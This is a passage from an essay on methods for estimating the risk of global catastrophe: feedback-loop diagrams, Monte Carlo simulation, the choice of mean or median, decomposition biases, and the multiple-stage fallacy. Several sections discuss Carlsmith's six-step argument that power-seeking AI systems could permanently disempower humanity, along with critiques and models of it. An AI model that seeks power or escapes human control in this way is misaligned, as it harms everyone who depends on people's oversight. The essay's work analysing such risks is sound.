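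Reinforcing loops can destabilise a system, while balancing loops tend to stabilise it, even when the system is harmful. Arnscheidt, Beard and colleagues (2025), in *Systemic contributions to global catastrophic risk*, give the example of the fossil fuel industry, where subsidies and disinformation campaigns have helped preserve a system that is warming the planet.

The signs on the arrows don't show how strong each loop is. The same diagram, with a plus sign on every arrow, can describe a brief scare or a runaway arms race between two countries. Suppose one country adds $10 billion to its military budget, and each country then responds to every increase by the other with an increase half as large ($5 billion, then $2.5 billion, and so on). The increases add up to $20 billion. If each response is 90% of the other country's increase, the total is $100 billion. At 110%, the total keeps growing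 until something outside the loop stops it.

### Climate change, food and collapse

The most detailed causal loop diagram of a route to catastrophe is probably the one by Richards, Lupton and Allwood (2021), in *Re-framing the threat of global warming*. They wanted to know how climate change could cause societies to collapse through food shortages, and to base every arrow on evidence. Because there has been no collapse in modern times to study, they looked for research on three outcomes that contributed to past collapses: deaths from starvation, deaths from conflict, and emigration.

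Richards and colleagues reviewed about 3,000 publications and kept 41 that used data from 1990 onwards to examine this route. Of these, 20 dealt with conflict, 12 with emigration and 9 with starvation. The team drew a diagram for each study and then combined all 41. The diagrams had about 950 variables and 1,150 links in total, which the team reduced to 39 variables and 105 links.

Most of the reduction came from grouping similar variables. Drought, sea level rise and crop disease, for example, became parts of "environmental risk factors". The team also converted everything to the scale of a nation, so a household's food imports became part of national food trade. Where a study linked international food prices directly to conflict, they replaced the direct link with a chain from international prices to national prices, access to food, food insecurity and then conflict. Where studies disagreed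 about the direction of an effect, they chose the version with the most support.

In the finished diagram, extreme weather and other effects of climate change damage harvests, which reduces the supply of food and raises its price. Food insecurity then leads to starvation, conflict, migration, economic shocks and political instability. Conflict makes food scarcer, and migrants add to demand for food in the countries where they arrive. Software counted 32,000 feedback loops in the diagram.

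That number counts the ways an effect can come back to its source, but doesn't measure their strength. Many of the loops share most of their links, and the count would have been different if the team had merged the variables in another way.

The thickness of each line in the diagram shows how much evidence the team found for that link, and the colour shows the research method. For instance, researchers have mostly used statistics to study the link from food insecurity to conflict, and interviews and surveys to study the links to migration and starvation. This is useful for planning research, but the thickness of a line doesn't show the size of the effect, and a thin or missing line may mark a link that nobody has examined. Richards and colleagues found no empirical study of the last step, from starvation, conflict and emigration to collapse.

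They also acknowledge that the diagram is qualitative and static. It can't show delays, sudden changes, or how much hunger it takes to set off a war. Researchers know roughly how little food a person can survive on, but have no comparable thresholds for conflict or emigration. Turning the diagram into a dynamic Bayesian network would take a huge amount of work. Even if every variable had only two states, the 105 links among its 39 variables would require at least 528 probabilities, assuming each variable also depends on its own previous value.

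### Simulation

An analyst can find out what a set of loops does over time by replacing the signs with equations and running them on a computer, a method called system dynamics. The best-known example is World3, the model behind the 1972 book *The Limits to Growth*. It simulates population and industry growing on a planet with finite resources, to test whether they overshoot those limits and collapse. Richards and colleagues consider it the leading model of its kind, but it represents the world as a single unit, with no food trade, war or migration between countries.

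Simulation can show that one response has two opposite effects. *Reinforcing feedback loop between climate impact and agriculture emissions* models a food system that expands production to make up for losses caused by climate change. This forms a balancing loop for the food supply, but the extra farming also adds emissions. Without policies or technologies to prevent it, the response can worsen climate change and cause further food losses.

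A single run of such a model gives one path into the future. To estimate a probability, an analyst can add random shocks, run the model thousands of times, and calculate the fraction of runs that end in collapse. That fraction depends on every equation in the model, including those for thresholds that nobody has measured.

System dynamics models usually work with totals and averages, which can hide differences that determine the outcome. Governments often restrict food exports when prices jump, and Arnscheidt and colleagues note that this usually pushes prices up further. In a hypothetical group of ten exporting countries, the most nervous bans exports when prices have risen by 10%, the next at 20%, and so on up to 100%, and each ban adds ten percentage points to the price rise. A bad harvest that raises prices by 10% sets off the first ban, which sets off the next, until all ten countries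 have stopped exporting. If the country with the 20% limit had waited until 30%, there would have been one ban instead of ten, even though the average limit would have risen only from 55% to 56%.

An agent-based simulation can capture this because it represents each country separately and gives it rules for responding to the others. Jackson and colleagues mention the method as an option for AI risk, where attackers and defenders keep adapting to each other. But someone has to supply a rule for every agent, and as the example shows, a small mistake in one rule can change the result completely. It is also hard to trace why a large simulation produced a particular outcome, whereas a reader of a Bayesian network can look up each conditional probability.

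### Risk from the system as a whole

Arnscheidt and colleagues think research on global catastrophe has focused too much on separate hazards, such as asteroids, pandemics and nuclear weapons. They argue that most of the risk comes from the global system, the worldwide web of economic, political and cultural relations that people depend on. Their framework divides the system's contribution to the risk into four parts.

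- **Hazards** are the events or processes that could directly start a catastrophe. Some, like asteroids, come from outside the system, but many of the most worrying ones come from within it, because companies and governments gain from creating them.
- **Vulnerability** is whatever determines how much damage a hazard does. The world now relies on a few staple crops from a few countries, for example, so losing one of them would do more harm than it once would have.
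- **Amplification** is the process by which the damage grows beyond the hazard's direct effects. A nuclear war could cool the climate and cause famine in countries that no bomb had hit.
- **Latent risk** stays dormant until conditions change. If people cooled the planet by spraying particles into the upper atmosphere, and the spraying suddenly stopped, temperatures would rise very quickly.

Vulnerability is closely related to the problem of the two safeguards. Arnscheidt and colleagues borrow a thought experiment in which someone leans 100 ladders against a wall and ties them together. Each ladder becomes less likely to fall, but if one falls, they all do. Global trade works in a similar way. A country with a poor harvest can buy food from abroad, which makes local famines rarer, but a large enough shock can spread to every country. Someone who estimated the risk of famine country by country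 and multiplied the results would miss the risk of such a shared shock.

Because of latent risk, separate maps for separate dangers can mislead. Suppose governments have been spraying particles for decades to cool the planet when a nuclear war ends the programme. The survivors could then face rapid warming after any nuclear winter had passed. A map of climate risk might give the end of spraying a low probability, and a map of nuclear risk might leave it out, so neither would show that a nuclear war makes rapid warming likely too.

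### Can a chain of events capture a systemic cause?

Many researchers object that step-by-step models leave out the causes that matter most. In *Risk assessment at AGI companies*, Koessler and Schuett (2023) doubt that fault trees and event trees on their own can give much insight into catastrophic risks from AI, because these risks involve technical, economic and political factors that interact. They suggest adding causal maps, cross-impact analysis and system-theoretic process analysis, an engineering method for finding ways a system's controls could fail to have their intended effect. Arnscheidt and colleagues say that even their own framing of risk, in which hazards strike with some probability, works poorly when hazards develop slowly or trigger one another.

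The objection is strong against simple chains but weaker against networks. Much of what researchers call systemic involves no feedback loop. If a war halts trade, which causes famine, which topples governments, an acyclic network can represent the cascade as long as each event happens once. Jackson and colleagues cite work on industrial plants in which engineers used Bayesian networks to model how a small failure in one unit spreads into a major disaster. You can add a common cause as one more node, and represent two hazards that are worse together with a suitable entry in a probability table. But a static network can't represent real feedback, such as an arms race.

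Defenders of factor maps can also reply that a loop diagram alone doesn't give a probability. A government can't use the diagram by Richards and colleagues to judge whether collapse through hunger is more likely than a pandemic, or whether grain reserves would lower the risk more than irrigation. Arnscheidt and colleagues partly agree. They value newer approaches that trace chains of cause and effect instead of estimating risks, but they think a focus on risk lets people speak clearly about the worst outcomes.

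They have a more basic doubt about probabilities, though. If nobody can know the full state of the global system, nobody can list all the possible outcomes, let alone say how likely each one is. Adding nodes to a network doesn't resolve this doubt, because the missing interactions are the ones nobody has thought of. The doubt also applies to a loop diagram, which contains only the links someone has drawn.

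The two kinds of diagram work best in sequence. An analyst can draw the loops first, look for factors that affect many branches at once, and put those in the network as common causes. If a loop seems strong enough to change the total within the forecast period, the analyst can repeat its nodes at successive times and leave the rest of the network static. Participants in the 2026 workshop expected the field to need several models with different structures. According to Jackson and colleagues, two models can disagree about the total damage and still rank the same policies in the same order, which may be enough for someone choosing between policies.

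## How is uncertainty about the inputs carried through to the result?

In the example of the two safeguards, each failed 42% of the time when tension was high and 2% of the time when it was low. An analyst whose map has no node for tension can still record this with a distribution that gives the failure rate a 20% chance of being 42% and an 80% chance of being 2%. Most inputs to a map of catastrophe also need distributions, because an expert who says "10%" rarely means exactly 10%. The analyst then has to combine dozens of these distributions into one for the target quantity and decide which number to take from it.

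### What a distribution over a probability means

A probability already measures uncertainty, so it isn't obvious what it means to be uncertain about one. In *Do We Need Higher-Order Probabilities and, If So, What Do They Mean?*, Pearl (2013) argues that a distribution over a probability describes how far the estimate would move if someone learned more about the event's causes, which in a network are mainly its direct parents. He compares an ordinary coin with one made by a dishonest gambler, which has an 80% chance of being fair, a 10% chance of landing heads 60% of the time, and a 10% chance of landing heads 40% of the time. Both coins have a 50% chance of heads on the next toss, so someone betting on that toss should treat them alike. But a confession from the gambler would change the estimate for the second coin.

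Kyburg (2013) states in *Higher Order Probabilities* that a person's probability for an event must equal the mean of the distribution over its possible probabilities. Otherwise, an opponent could offer bets that exploit the difference. For example, if a treaty's chance of failing is equally likely to be 10% or 30%, a bettor should treat it as 20%.

The same probability distribution can represent different kinds of uncertainty. Suppose a distribution for the chance of a laboratory leak puts half its weight on 1% and half on 9%. It might describe one analyst who can't decide between the two figures, or a panel in which half the experts firmly believe each. Or the chance might depend on whether the laboratory's air filter is faulty, which nobody has checked. The mean is 5% in every case, but an inspector could check the filter in an afternoon, while the experts might disagree for years and both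 camps might be wrong.

An expert's own range may also fail to reflect how much other experts disagree. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* tested, in its ransomware study, whether experts gave wider ranges when their best guesses were further from the group's average. The correlation averaged 0.38 but ranged from 0.08 for one expert to 0.8 for another, so some experts with unusual views hardly widened their ranges to allow for the group being right.

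### Monte Carlo simulation

Analysts usually combine the distributions by Monte Carlo simulation, which means calculating the map many times with randomly drawn inputs:

1. Give every uncertain input a distribution.
2. Draw one value for each input, starting with the nodes that have no parents and moving on to those whose distributions depend on the values already drawn.
3. Calculate the target quantity as if those values were certain.
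4. Record the result and repeat, usually thousands of times.
5. Sort the results. Their average is the mean, the middle one is the median, and 90% of them lie between the 5th and 95th percentiles.

When the target is the probability of a catastrophe, each run produces a probability rather than simulating whether the catastrophe happens. In the simulation by Murray and colleagues, all the randomness comes from uncertainty about the inputs, and none from luck in a particular year. An analyst who wants to include both can use an outer loop that draws the inputs and an inner loop that simulates what happens given those inputs. Murray and colleagues left out the inner loop for simplicity. Their experts' ranges cover uncertainty about the average damage from an attack, not how much damage varies between attacks. They warn that this probably makes the total too low if a few extreme attacks do much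 of the harm, and they recommend modelling such attacks separately.

### Which average?

Suppose a catastrophe requires three steps. The probability of each step is uncertain: there is a 40% chance that it is 0.5 and a 60% chance that it is 0.01. If the three are independent, there are four possible results:

| Steps with the high value | Chance of this case | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
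| Three | 6.4% | 0.125 |
| Two | 28.8% | 0.0025 |
| One | 43.2% | 0.00005 |
| None | 21.6% | 0.000001 |

The mean probability of catastrophe is about 0.0087 and the median is 0.00005. The mean is about 175 times the median because 92% of the mean comes from the top row.

If the three steps are instead always high or low together, perhaps because they all depend on the same unknown fact, there is a 40% chance that the probability of catastrophe is 0.125 and a 60% chance that it is 0.000001. The mean rises to 0.05, so a catastrophe is almost six times as likely as before. But the median falls to 0.000001, so someone who looked only at medians would wrongly conclude that the connection between the steps had made a catastrophe fifty times less likely.

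A decision based on expected value needs the mean. If the catastrophe would cost $1 trillion, the expected loss is $8.7 billion when the steps are independent and $50 billion when they move together. A government that used the median in the independent case would put the loss at $50 million and reject a $1 billion programme that could remove the whole risk.

The median shows where the estimate would probably end up if someone learned the true values. In the independent case, there is a 65% chance that the probability of catastrophe would turn out to be 0.00005 or less. A reader who knows this won't be surprised if research makes the danger look much smaller, and can see that the mean depends on a case with about a one in sixteen chance. In the ransomware study, which used real experts, their mean estimate of total risk also exceeded at least three quarters of the simulated results.

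The mean also takes more runs to estimate. In 100 runs of the independent example, about six should fall in the top row, but four or nine easily could, which would put the estimated mean anywhere from 0.006 to 0.012. With 5,000 runs, the typical error shrinks to about 5%.

An analyst who wants only the mean may not need a simulation at all. Each step has a mean of 0.206, and 0.206³ is 0.0087, the correct answer. More generally, an analyst can put the mean of every probability into a Bayesian network and get the correct mean for the target, so long as the doubts about the different numbers are independent. As with the attackers and their success rates earlier, the shortcut fails when two uncertain numbers move together. For two factors x and y, the mean of the product is

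E[xy] = E[x] × E[y] + cov(x, y)

where E stands for the mean and cov, the covariance, measures how far the two rise and fall together. For two of the steps above, the first term is 0.042. If they always match, the covariance adds 0.058, which more than doubles the answer. The shortcut also fails when the same uncertain number enters the calculation repeatedly, as in the earlier example of a yearly risk that was either zero or 4% for a whole century.

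### The Fermi paradox

The best-known product of uncertain factors is the Drake equation, which people often use to estimate the number of civilisations in the galaxy. It multiplies seven factors, including the fraction of habitable planets on which life appears and how long a civilisation stays detectable. The galaxy has hundreds of billions of stars, so even a modest chance of intelligent life around each one implies many civilisations, and in 1950 the physicist Enrico Fermi asked why nobody had seen any aliens. *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (Sandberg, Drexler and Ord, 2018) argues that this puzzle comes from using a single best guess for each factor.

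"Dissolving the Fermi Paradox" begins with a toy model that multiplies nine factors, each equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 0.2. The best guess for each is 0.1, so the chance of a civilisation around any one star is one in a billion. A galaxy of 100 billion stars should then contain about 100 civilisations, and the chance that it contains none is about 4 in 10⁴⁴. But when the factors are drawn at random, the galaxy is empty in 21% of cases. The expected number of civilisations is still 100, because galaxies with thousands of civilisations make up for those with none.

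For a more realistic version, they repeatedly picked a value for each factor at random from the published estimates and multiplied the values together. The mean was 53 million civilisations and the median was 100, but 30% of the results were below one. When they instead used their own judgement of what scientists know, the mean was 27 million, the median was 0.32, and the chance of a number below one was 52%. They treat this as the chance that humanity is alone in the galaxy. Most of the spread came from the rate at which life begins, because they thought estimates of it could be wrong by dozens of powers of ten. Even with the most optimistic published guess for every other factor, the chance of being alone was 41%.

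The silence is further evidence, and it raises the 52% to between 53% and 99.6%, depending on what kinds of alien activity people would have noticed. The update mostly lowers the estimate of how often life begins, since that was the least certain factor. It hardly changes the estimate of how long civilisations last, so Sandberg and colleagues consider the silence very weak evidence that humanity will soon go extinct.

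### From aliens to AI

A health economist writing under the pseudonym Froolow applied the same method to AI in *Dissolving AI Risk*, an entry in a 2022 essay contest run by a grantmaker called the Future Fund. It builds on Joseph Carlsmith's argument, which has six steps, each conditional on the ones before:

1. It becomes feasible by 2070 to build AI systems with advanced abilities that can plan and that understand their strategic situation.
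2. People have strong incentives to build them.
3. Systems that don't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that do but still look attractive to use.
4. Some systems in use seek power in this way and cause over $1 trillion of damage.
5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power.
6. The result is an existential catastrophe.

Carlsmith's original estimates multiplied to about 5%. Froolow surveyed 42 people from online forums, using a version of Carlsmith's model that assumed the AI would be invented and excluded catastrophes that people deliberately told it to cause. Multiplying the average answers to the six questions gave 18.7%. Froolow then built 5,000 synthetic forecasts, each made by picking one person's answer at random for each question and multiplying the six. The headline average of these forecasts was only 1.6%, and about half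 were below 3%, which the Future Fund had said would lead it to make major changes. Froolow concluded that we probably live in a world where the risk is low.

The synthetic forecasts tend to be low because each is a product of probabilities, none of which can exceed 100%, so a single answer of 1% keeps the product at or below 1%. The 1.6% also depends on the choice of average. It is a geometric mean of odds, where the odds of an event with probability p are p / (1 − p). To calculate it, an analyst multiplies the odds from n forecasts, takes the nth root, and converts the result back to a probability.

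Several commenters on the essay objected that, by the law of total probability, an average over possible worlds has to be the ordinary mean. Froolow's own results gave a 7.6% chance of a world where the risk was above 35%. Those worlds alone contribute at least 2.7% (0.076 × 0.35) to the total risk, so the total can't be 1.6%. The ordinary mean of the synthetic forecasts was 9.65%.

One commenter described a bet that wins $80 or loses $20, with the chance of winning equally likely to be 1% or 49%. The mean chance is 25%, which gives an expected gain of $5, so the bet is worth taking. Someone who used the geometric mean of odds, which gives about 9%, would refuse it. Some commenters accepted that there are decent arguments for using the geometric mean to combine different people's forecasts of the same event, but the bet involves no disagreement between people. Froolow weakly preferred the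 geometric mean and defended the distribution as the real result.

Another commenter showed that the simulation was unnecessary for finding the ordinary mean, which should equal the product of the mean answers to the six questions. Froolow checked and got 9.74%, slightly above the simulation's 9.65%, apparently because some answers were missing. The drop from 18.7% to 9.65% therefore came from averaging the answers differently, not from carrying the uncertainty through. The 18.7% was a product of geometric means of odds.

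Mixing different people's answers in one simulation run creates a separate problem. Suppose one person gives each of six steps a 10% chance and another gives each 99%. Multiplying each person's answers gives one in a million and 94%, which average 47%. If a simulation picks each step's answer from either person at random, the mean is only 2.6%. When Froolow kept each respondent's answers together, the ordinary mean was 17.3% and the geometric mean of odds was 2.3%. Froolow thought the difference wasn't enough to overturn the argument, but keeping answers together nearly doubles the ordinary mean, which is the figure needed for a decision. This is also a good reason to take all the values in a run from one expert, as Murray and colleagues later did.

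The headline figure was also sensitive to extreme answers. When a commenter asked about them and Froolow removed the lowest 10%, the geometric mean rose from 1.6% to about 7%.

The deepest objection is that the spread of respondents' answers doesn't show how much the risk varies across possible worlds. The survey would record 50% both for a respondent who thinks the outcome hangs on something like a coin toss and for one who thinks making AI safe is either easy, with a 1% risk, or nearly hopeless, with a 99% risk. A commenter added that a 10% risk can be an even chance of 9.9% or 10.1%, an even chance of 1% or 19%, or a 10% chance of 99.1% and a 90% chance of 0.1%. Pearl credits the statistician Bruno de Finetti with the same warning, that a clever choice of conditions can produce any distribution without changing the probability.

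Froolow replied with the example of a house that seems to have a 10% chance of catching fire each year. If a bad electrician did the wiring, the chance is 50%, and otherwise it is 1%. The owner should find out who did the wiring, because precautions suited to a 10% risk are wrong for either house. This is a good argument for distributions when someone can identify a fact that would change the probability, but the survey asked people for probabilities without asking for such facts.

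### The 2023 model

*A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* (Martin, Chrisman and Englander, 2023) turns Carlsmith's argument into an interactive influence diagram of about 150 objects. The diagram was part of the Modelling Transformative AI Risk project, which had already published a map without numbers. Users set a slider for each of the six steps, or choose the answers of experts who reviewed Carlsmith's report for the foundation Open Philanthropy.

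A separate part of the diagram holds "outside view" arguments, which compare the prediction with similar ones instead of examining its steps. They cover what happens when a more capable species arrives, whether this century is likely to be the most important in history, and how accurate past predictions of doom, futurists and technology forecasters have been. Users rate how strongly these arguments suggest a catastrophe, then choose how much weight to give them relative to the six steps.

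The reviewers' own totals had a median of 9.15% but varied widely. To represent this variation, Martin and colleagues fitted a logit-normal distribution to the answers for each step. In this distribution, the logarithm of the odds follows a bell curve, which keeps every probability between 0 and 1. They call the result "meta-uncertainty". After they multiplied the six distributions, about 10% of the resulting distribution was above 17% and 5% was above 27%, but half was below 1%.

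They read the curve as the share of experts who would hold each view. That reading can't be quite right, since half of the actual reviewers had totals of 9.15% or more. The model draws the six answers independently, so it creates many simulated experts who are pessimistic about some steps and optimistic about others.

Their sensitivity test starts with Carlsmith's 5% estimate and gradually widens the distribution around each of the six inputs. The median falls to about 0.75%, while the mean dips only slightly. The mean wouldn't change at all if they held the mean of each input fixed instead of the median. They conclude that the fall in risk Froolow reported is not a fall in the probability of a catastrophe, because that probability is the mean. In the Fermi case the effect is real, because the question there is how much of the distribution is below one civilisation, and widening it changes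 that amount.

Some researchers think AI will cause a catastrophe unless people solve several problems in time. An argument with this structure reverses the illusion. If the three steps in the worked example were all necessary for survival instead, the median probability of catastrophe would be 99.995% and the mean would be 99.1%. Greater uncertainty about the inputs pushes the median towards safety in Carlsmith's version and towards catastrophe in this one. Martin and colleagues think analysts should be uncertain about which structure is right and suggest building both and comparing them, though their published model contained only Carlsmith's.

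### What later models changed

The AI inputs to both models, the expert reviews and Froolow's survey, date from 2022. Martin and colleagues date the reviews to August, a few months before the release of ChatGPT. By then, Carlsmith had already raised his own estimate to about 10%. These inputs record what a few dozen people believed at the time, and updating them would mean asking people again.

The 2025 cybercrime model in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* avoids this because it takes an AI's benchmark score as an input. Analysts can also enter a distribution if the score is uncertain or attackers use several systems. Because many steps of an attack depend on the same score, the model also captures some of the tendency for steps to get easier together, which the 2023 model left out.

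The newer model forecasts losses over a single year, so it can be checked against what happens, whereas a forecast for 2070 can't yet be. Murray and colleagues point out that if a model predicts a tenfold rise in damage and reported losses hardly change, something in the model is wrong. But the model covers only money lost to cybercrime, so although it improves on the earlier methods, it doesn't provide a newer estimate of existential risk. Its setting for the best available AI dates from October 2025. Once an AI solves the hardest task the experts considered, analysts need harder tasks and a new round of estimates.

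## Does breaking a probability into parts make the estimate better?

A factor map takes far more work than a single guess, and is worth doing only if the resulting estimate tends to be more accurate. Psychologists have compared the two approaches since the 1970s, using questions whose answers they could look up. Decomposition improved the estimates for some questions and worsened them for others. It can also introduce errors that depend on how the analyst draws the map.

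### When decomposition helps

In 1975, J. Scott Armstrong and colleagues asked people questions such as how many packs of Polaroid colour film Americans had used in 1970. Some people guessed the answer directly, while others estimated pieces of it, such as the number of families and the share that owned a Polaroid camera. The estimates built from pieces were more accurate, especially when people knew little about the subject.

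In 1994, Donald MacGregor and Armstrong tested the limits of this result with ten problems and 1,078 estimates from 280 people. Decomposition improved accuracy when the answer was an extreme number that people were very unsure about, but otherwise it often made estimates less accurate. They also reanalysed two older studies, in which decomposition had helped with nine extreme and uncertain problems but not with six others.

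The way errors combine explains much of this, because multiplying pieces is worthwhile only if people know the pieces much better than the whole. Suppose people are typically off by a factor of three on each of two pieces. If the errors are independent, they partly cancel, and the product is typically off by a factor of about 4.7 (3 to the power √2). That is much better than a direct guess that is off by a factor of ten, but much worse than one that is off by a factor of two.

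Errors in the individual estimates affect the total less when the analyst splits the future into mutually exclusive cases, because the total is then a weighted average and independent errors partly cancel. If the analyst's probability of catastrophe is typically off by ten percentage points in each of two equally likely cases, and those errors are independent, the total is typically off by about seven.

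Decomposition seems suited to estimating the probability of a catastrophe, which is probably both extreme and uncertain. But Armstrong's subjects had some idea how many families there were, and nobody has comparable knowledge of how often a limited nuclear war becomes an unlimited one. In a 1993 study, Max Henrion and colleagues asked people to express their uncertainty as whole probability distributions, and found that decomposition improved neither accuracy nor calibration.

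Such comparisons are easy to run with language models. In *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities*, Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues (2025) first tried 38 prompts on four models. Most prompts barely changed the accuracy of the forecasts. Mentioning base rates helped slightly, while encouraging Bayesian reasoning made the forecasts clearly worse. Bayesian reasoning needs the same kind of conditional probabilities as decomposition, though the two methods differ. The four models date from 2024, and newer ones may do better.

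### Missing and split branches

The experiment most relevant to factor maps, published by Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein in 1978, used a fault tree for a car that won't start. The full tree had six named branches, including the battery, the fuel system and vandalism, and a seventh for all other problems. People estimated how often each branch was the cause, and gave "all other problems" 7.8% on average.

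Other groups saw trees with three of the named branches missing. Anything missing belongs under "all other problems", so that branch should have grown by whatever the missing branches had received. It grew far too little:

| Branches removed | What "all other problems" should have received | What it received |
|---|---|---|
| Starting system, ignition, vandalism | 46.8% | 14.0% |
| Battery, fuel system, other engine faults | 61.1% | 22.7% |

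Experienced mechanics made the same mistake. So if a team forgets a route to catastrophe, adding a catch-all box for "other routes", like the ones in ASI-PATH, will probably account for only part of the missing risk.

Fischhoff and colleagues also found that people gave a branch more weight when it appeared as two separate branches. Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler built a general account of such effects in 1994, called support theory. In this theory, people judge a description of an event by how much support comes to mind for it, and

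judged P(A rather than B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

where s is the support. Naming the parts of A brings more support to mind, so s(A) is usually smaller than the sum of the supports for its parts. In one of their studies, people put the chance that a randomly chosen death was from natural causes at 58%. When people judged heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately, the three figures added up to 73%.

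Experts do this too. In a 1995 study, Donald Redelmeier and colleagues described a patient to doctors and asked each doctor to estimate the probability of just one of four outcomes, which ranged from death in hospital to survival for more than ten years. Exactly one of the four had to happen, but the average answers added up to 164%.

Naming parts can also lower an estimate. Steven Sloman and colleagues found in 2004 that people judged death from disease to be less likely when the question gave unusual diseases as examples, presumably because these examples drew attention away from the common ones.

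Craig Fox and Robert Clemen proposed in 2005 that people begin by spreading probability evenly over the listed categories and then adjust too little. That would explain the effects of both omitting branches and splitting them. It also means a map with five kinds of pandemic and one kind of nuclear war may overrate pandemics simply because its author knows more about them. An analyst can check for this by having one group estimate the whole and another estimate the parts. If the parts add up to much more than the whole, the wording is affecting at least one of the answers.

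### Carlsmith's six steps

The best-known test case for long chains is *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021), which gives a conditional probability for each of the six steps described earlier.

| Step, by 2070 | Probability | A reason it might not happen |
|---|---|---|
| Building capable, planning, strategically aware AI becomes feasible | 65% | Progress may be slower |
| There are strong incentives to build it | 80% | Specialised systems may do the work without such planning |
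| Safe systems are much harder to build than unsafe ones that look attractive | 40% | Training and testing may remove most power-seeking |
| Some systems seek power and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | Smaller accidents may make people act first |
| Nearly all of humanity permanently loses power | 40% | People may still regain control |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | The AI systems may create a good future |

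The product is 5.1%. Carlsmith would have added a percentage point or two for scenarios that don't fit every step, and described the estimate as unstable, varying between 1% and 10% with mood and whatever considerations came to mind. Using low-end or high-end figures for the steps gave results from 1% to 40%.

Carlsmith raised the estimate to above 10% in May 2022, but the note announcing this gave only the new total, so readers can't see which steps had changed. They can still revise the original figures themselves. For example, someone who regards the first two steps as certain and keeps the other four figures gets 9.9%.

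Carlsmith also tried a version with three steps, at 65%, 35% and 20%, which multiply to 4.6%. The close agreement between the versions is weaker evidence than it looks, because Carlsmith tried to keep them consistent.

A group of superforecasters later answered the same six questions, but their estimates were less consistent. They gave the last three steps probabilities of 25%, 5% and 40%, which multiply to 0.5%. The probability of the whole chain can't exceed that, even if the first three steps are certain, but the group put it at 1%. This doesn't prove that any individual was inconsistent because, as Beard and colleagues point out, combining a group's median answers to separate questions can give a very different result from its median answer to the whole.

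### The multiple-stage fallacy

Many critics think chains like Carlsmith's produce probabilities that are far too low. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky gave this objection its usual name in *The Multiple Stage Fallacy* (2016). His example is the statistician Nate Silver, who in August 2015 listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to get through to win the Republican presidential nomination. Silver gave each stage 50%, for a total of about 2%. By the following March, Trump had passed four of them. Silver's figures implied a 25% chance of passing the last two, while prediction markets put it at 74%.

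Yudkowsky describes three errors behind such estimates:

- **Too little updating.** Analysts may forget to assume that all the earlier stages have succeeded. Even if they remember, they find it hard to imagine how much that success would change their minds.
- **Missing alternatives.** Some of the listed stages may be unnecessary because there is another way to reach the outcome.
- **Middling probabilities.** People are reluctant to say 95%, so almost any outcome looks unlikely once the list of stages is long enough. This tempts a sceptic to keep adding stages.

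Trump's win alone doesn't show that Silver was wrong, since events with a 2% chance do happen. *Multiple stage fallacy*, a more careful statement of the charge, accepts that a low advance probability may have been reasonable, but criticizes Silver for implying that a candidate who had survived four stages would have at best an even chance at each of the remaining two.

The problem of updating gets worse as the list grows. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post discusses an estimate of the chance that cryonics will work, meaning that someone frozen after death will one day be revived. The estimate used around 30 separate probabilities and gave about a 3% chance that the freezing and storage would go well. If they did, a likely explanation would be that cryonics had become a large and successful industry, which would also be more likely to develop a way of reviving people. An analyst would have to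 make similar adjustments for nearly every later step.

Multiplying conditional probabilities is not itself a fallacy, because the rule is a theorem. Several commenters therefore disliked the name, because it lets a critic dismiss an estimate without finding a mistake in it. One commenter quoted a participant in the Good Judgment Project, a large forecasting tournament, who recalled that the top forecasters used the method all the time. This is only one person's recollection, but it counts against a general ban on the method.

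People may also make the opposite mistake when they don't split a question up. *The multi stage fallacy and the 10 lock problem* (2016) discusses the claim that people fail to multiply the probabilities in a chain of independent events, and suggests that Yudkowsky's analysis may help explain why. Perhaps people are used to situations where success at one stage makes the next more likely, and so treat independent stages as connected.

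### Which outcome needs the luck?

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who thinks a catastrophe is far more likely than not, applied the objection to Carlsmith in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*. He worries that the 5% mostly reflects the number of steps. If someone tries to sound reasonably uncertain by giving each of n steps about 50%, the total is about 1 in 2ⁿ, which is 1.6% for six steps and 12.5% for three. Carlsmith's figure is between the two.

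Soares was watching for the effect, but his own quick estimates still gave a lower total for the longer list. His estimates for the three-step version were 85%, 95% and 95%, which multiply to 77%. For the six-step version they were 85%, 100%, 90%, 95%, 95% and 100%, which multiply to about 69%.

Carlsmith had also restated the argument as reasons why things would be fine, to see whether the framing mattered. Soares replies that this doesn't help, because humanity is still safe if any one of the six steps fails, so giving every step 50% makes survival 98.4% likely. Soares recommends a separate argument in which survival needs several things to go right. For example, survival might require at least 20 years to prepare (50%), a fairly easy technical problem (75%) and a competent research culture (60%), which together give a 22.5% chance. These aren't Soares's real estimates, but they show how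 moderate-sounding numbers can produce a low chance of survival.

Carlsmith replied that people might not need all three to survive. With less than 20 years, for instance, they might still solve the problem if it is easy. Carlsmith also thinks that some claims do require several things to happen. For example, the chance of being struck by lightning while a shark is eating you, just after you have won the lottery, should be tiny. On this view, an analyst should split an argument only into claims that people can reasonably doubt separately. If one underlying fact makes several steps likely, the analyst should make that fact a separate step.

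Soares has since acknowledged that the obstacles to survival are correlated too. Listing more of them can't lower the chance of survival below the chance that humanity turns out to be much more competent than Soares expects.

Listing alternative routes to a disaster can make it seem too likely, just as listing necessary steps can make it seem too unlikely. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes this reverse of Yudkowsky's fallacy. If there are ten independent routes to a disaster and each has a 2% chance, the chance that at least one occurs is about 18%. If the analyst is reluctant to write down such small numbers and gives each route 7%, the result is about 52%. The experiments on unpacking suggest that this is a real danger, because people tend to assign too much probability to the parts when they judge them one at a time.

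### Rebuilding the estimate

Carlsmith and Soares disagree partly about facts and partly about structure. To see how much structure matters, keep Carlsmith's numbers and change the map.

The six-step chain assigns no risk to worlds where a middle step fails. Suppose the systems are feasible. There is then a 32% chance that the next two steps both hold, and in that case the last three steps lead to catastrophe 24.7% of the time. There is a 48% chance that the incentives exist but safety is easier than Carlsmith fears. People might still blunder, so put the risk there at 5%. In the remaining 20%, the incentives are weak, but someone might build the systems out of curiosity, so put the risk at 3%. The total is

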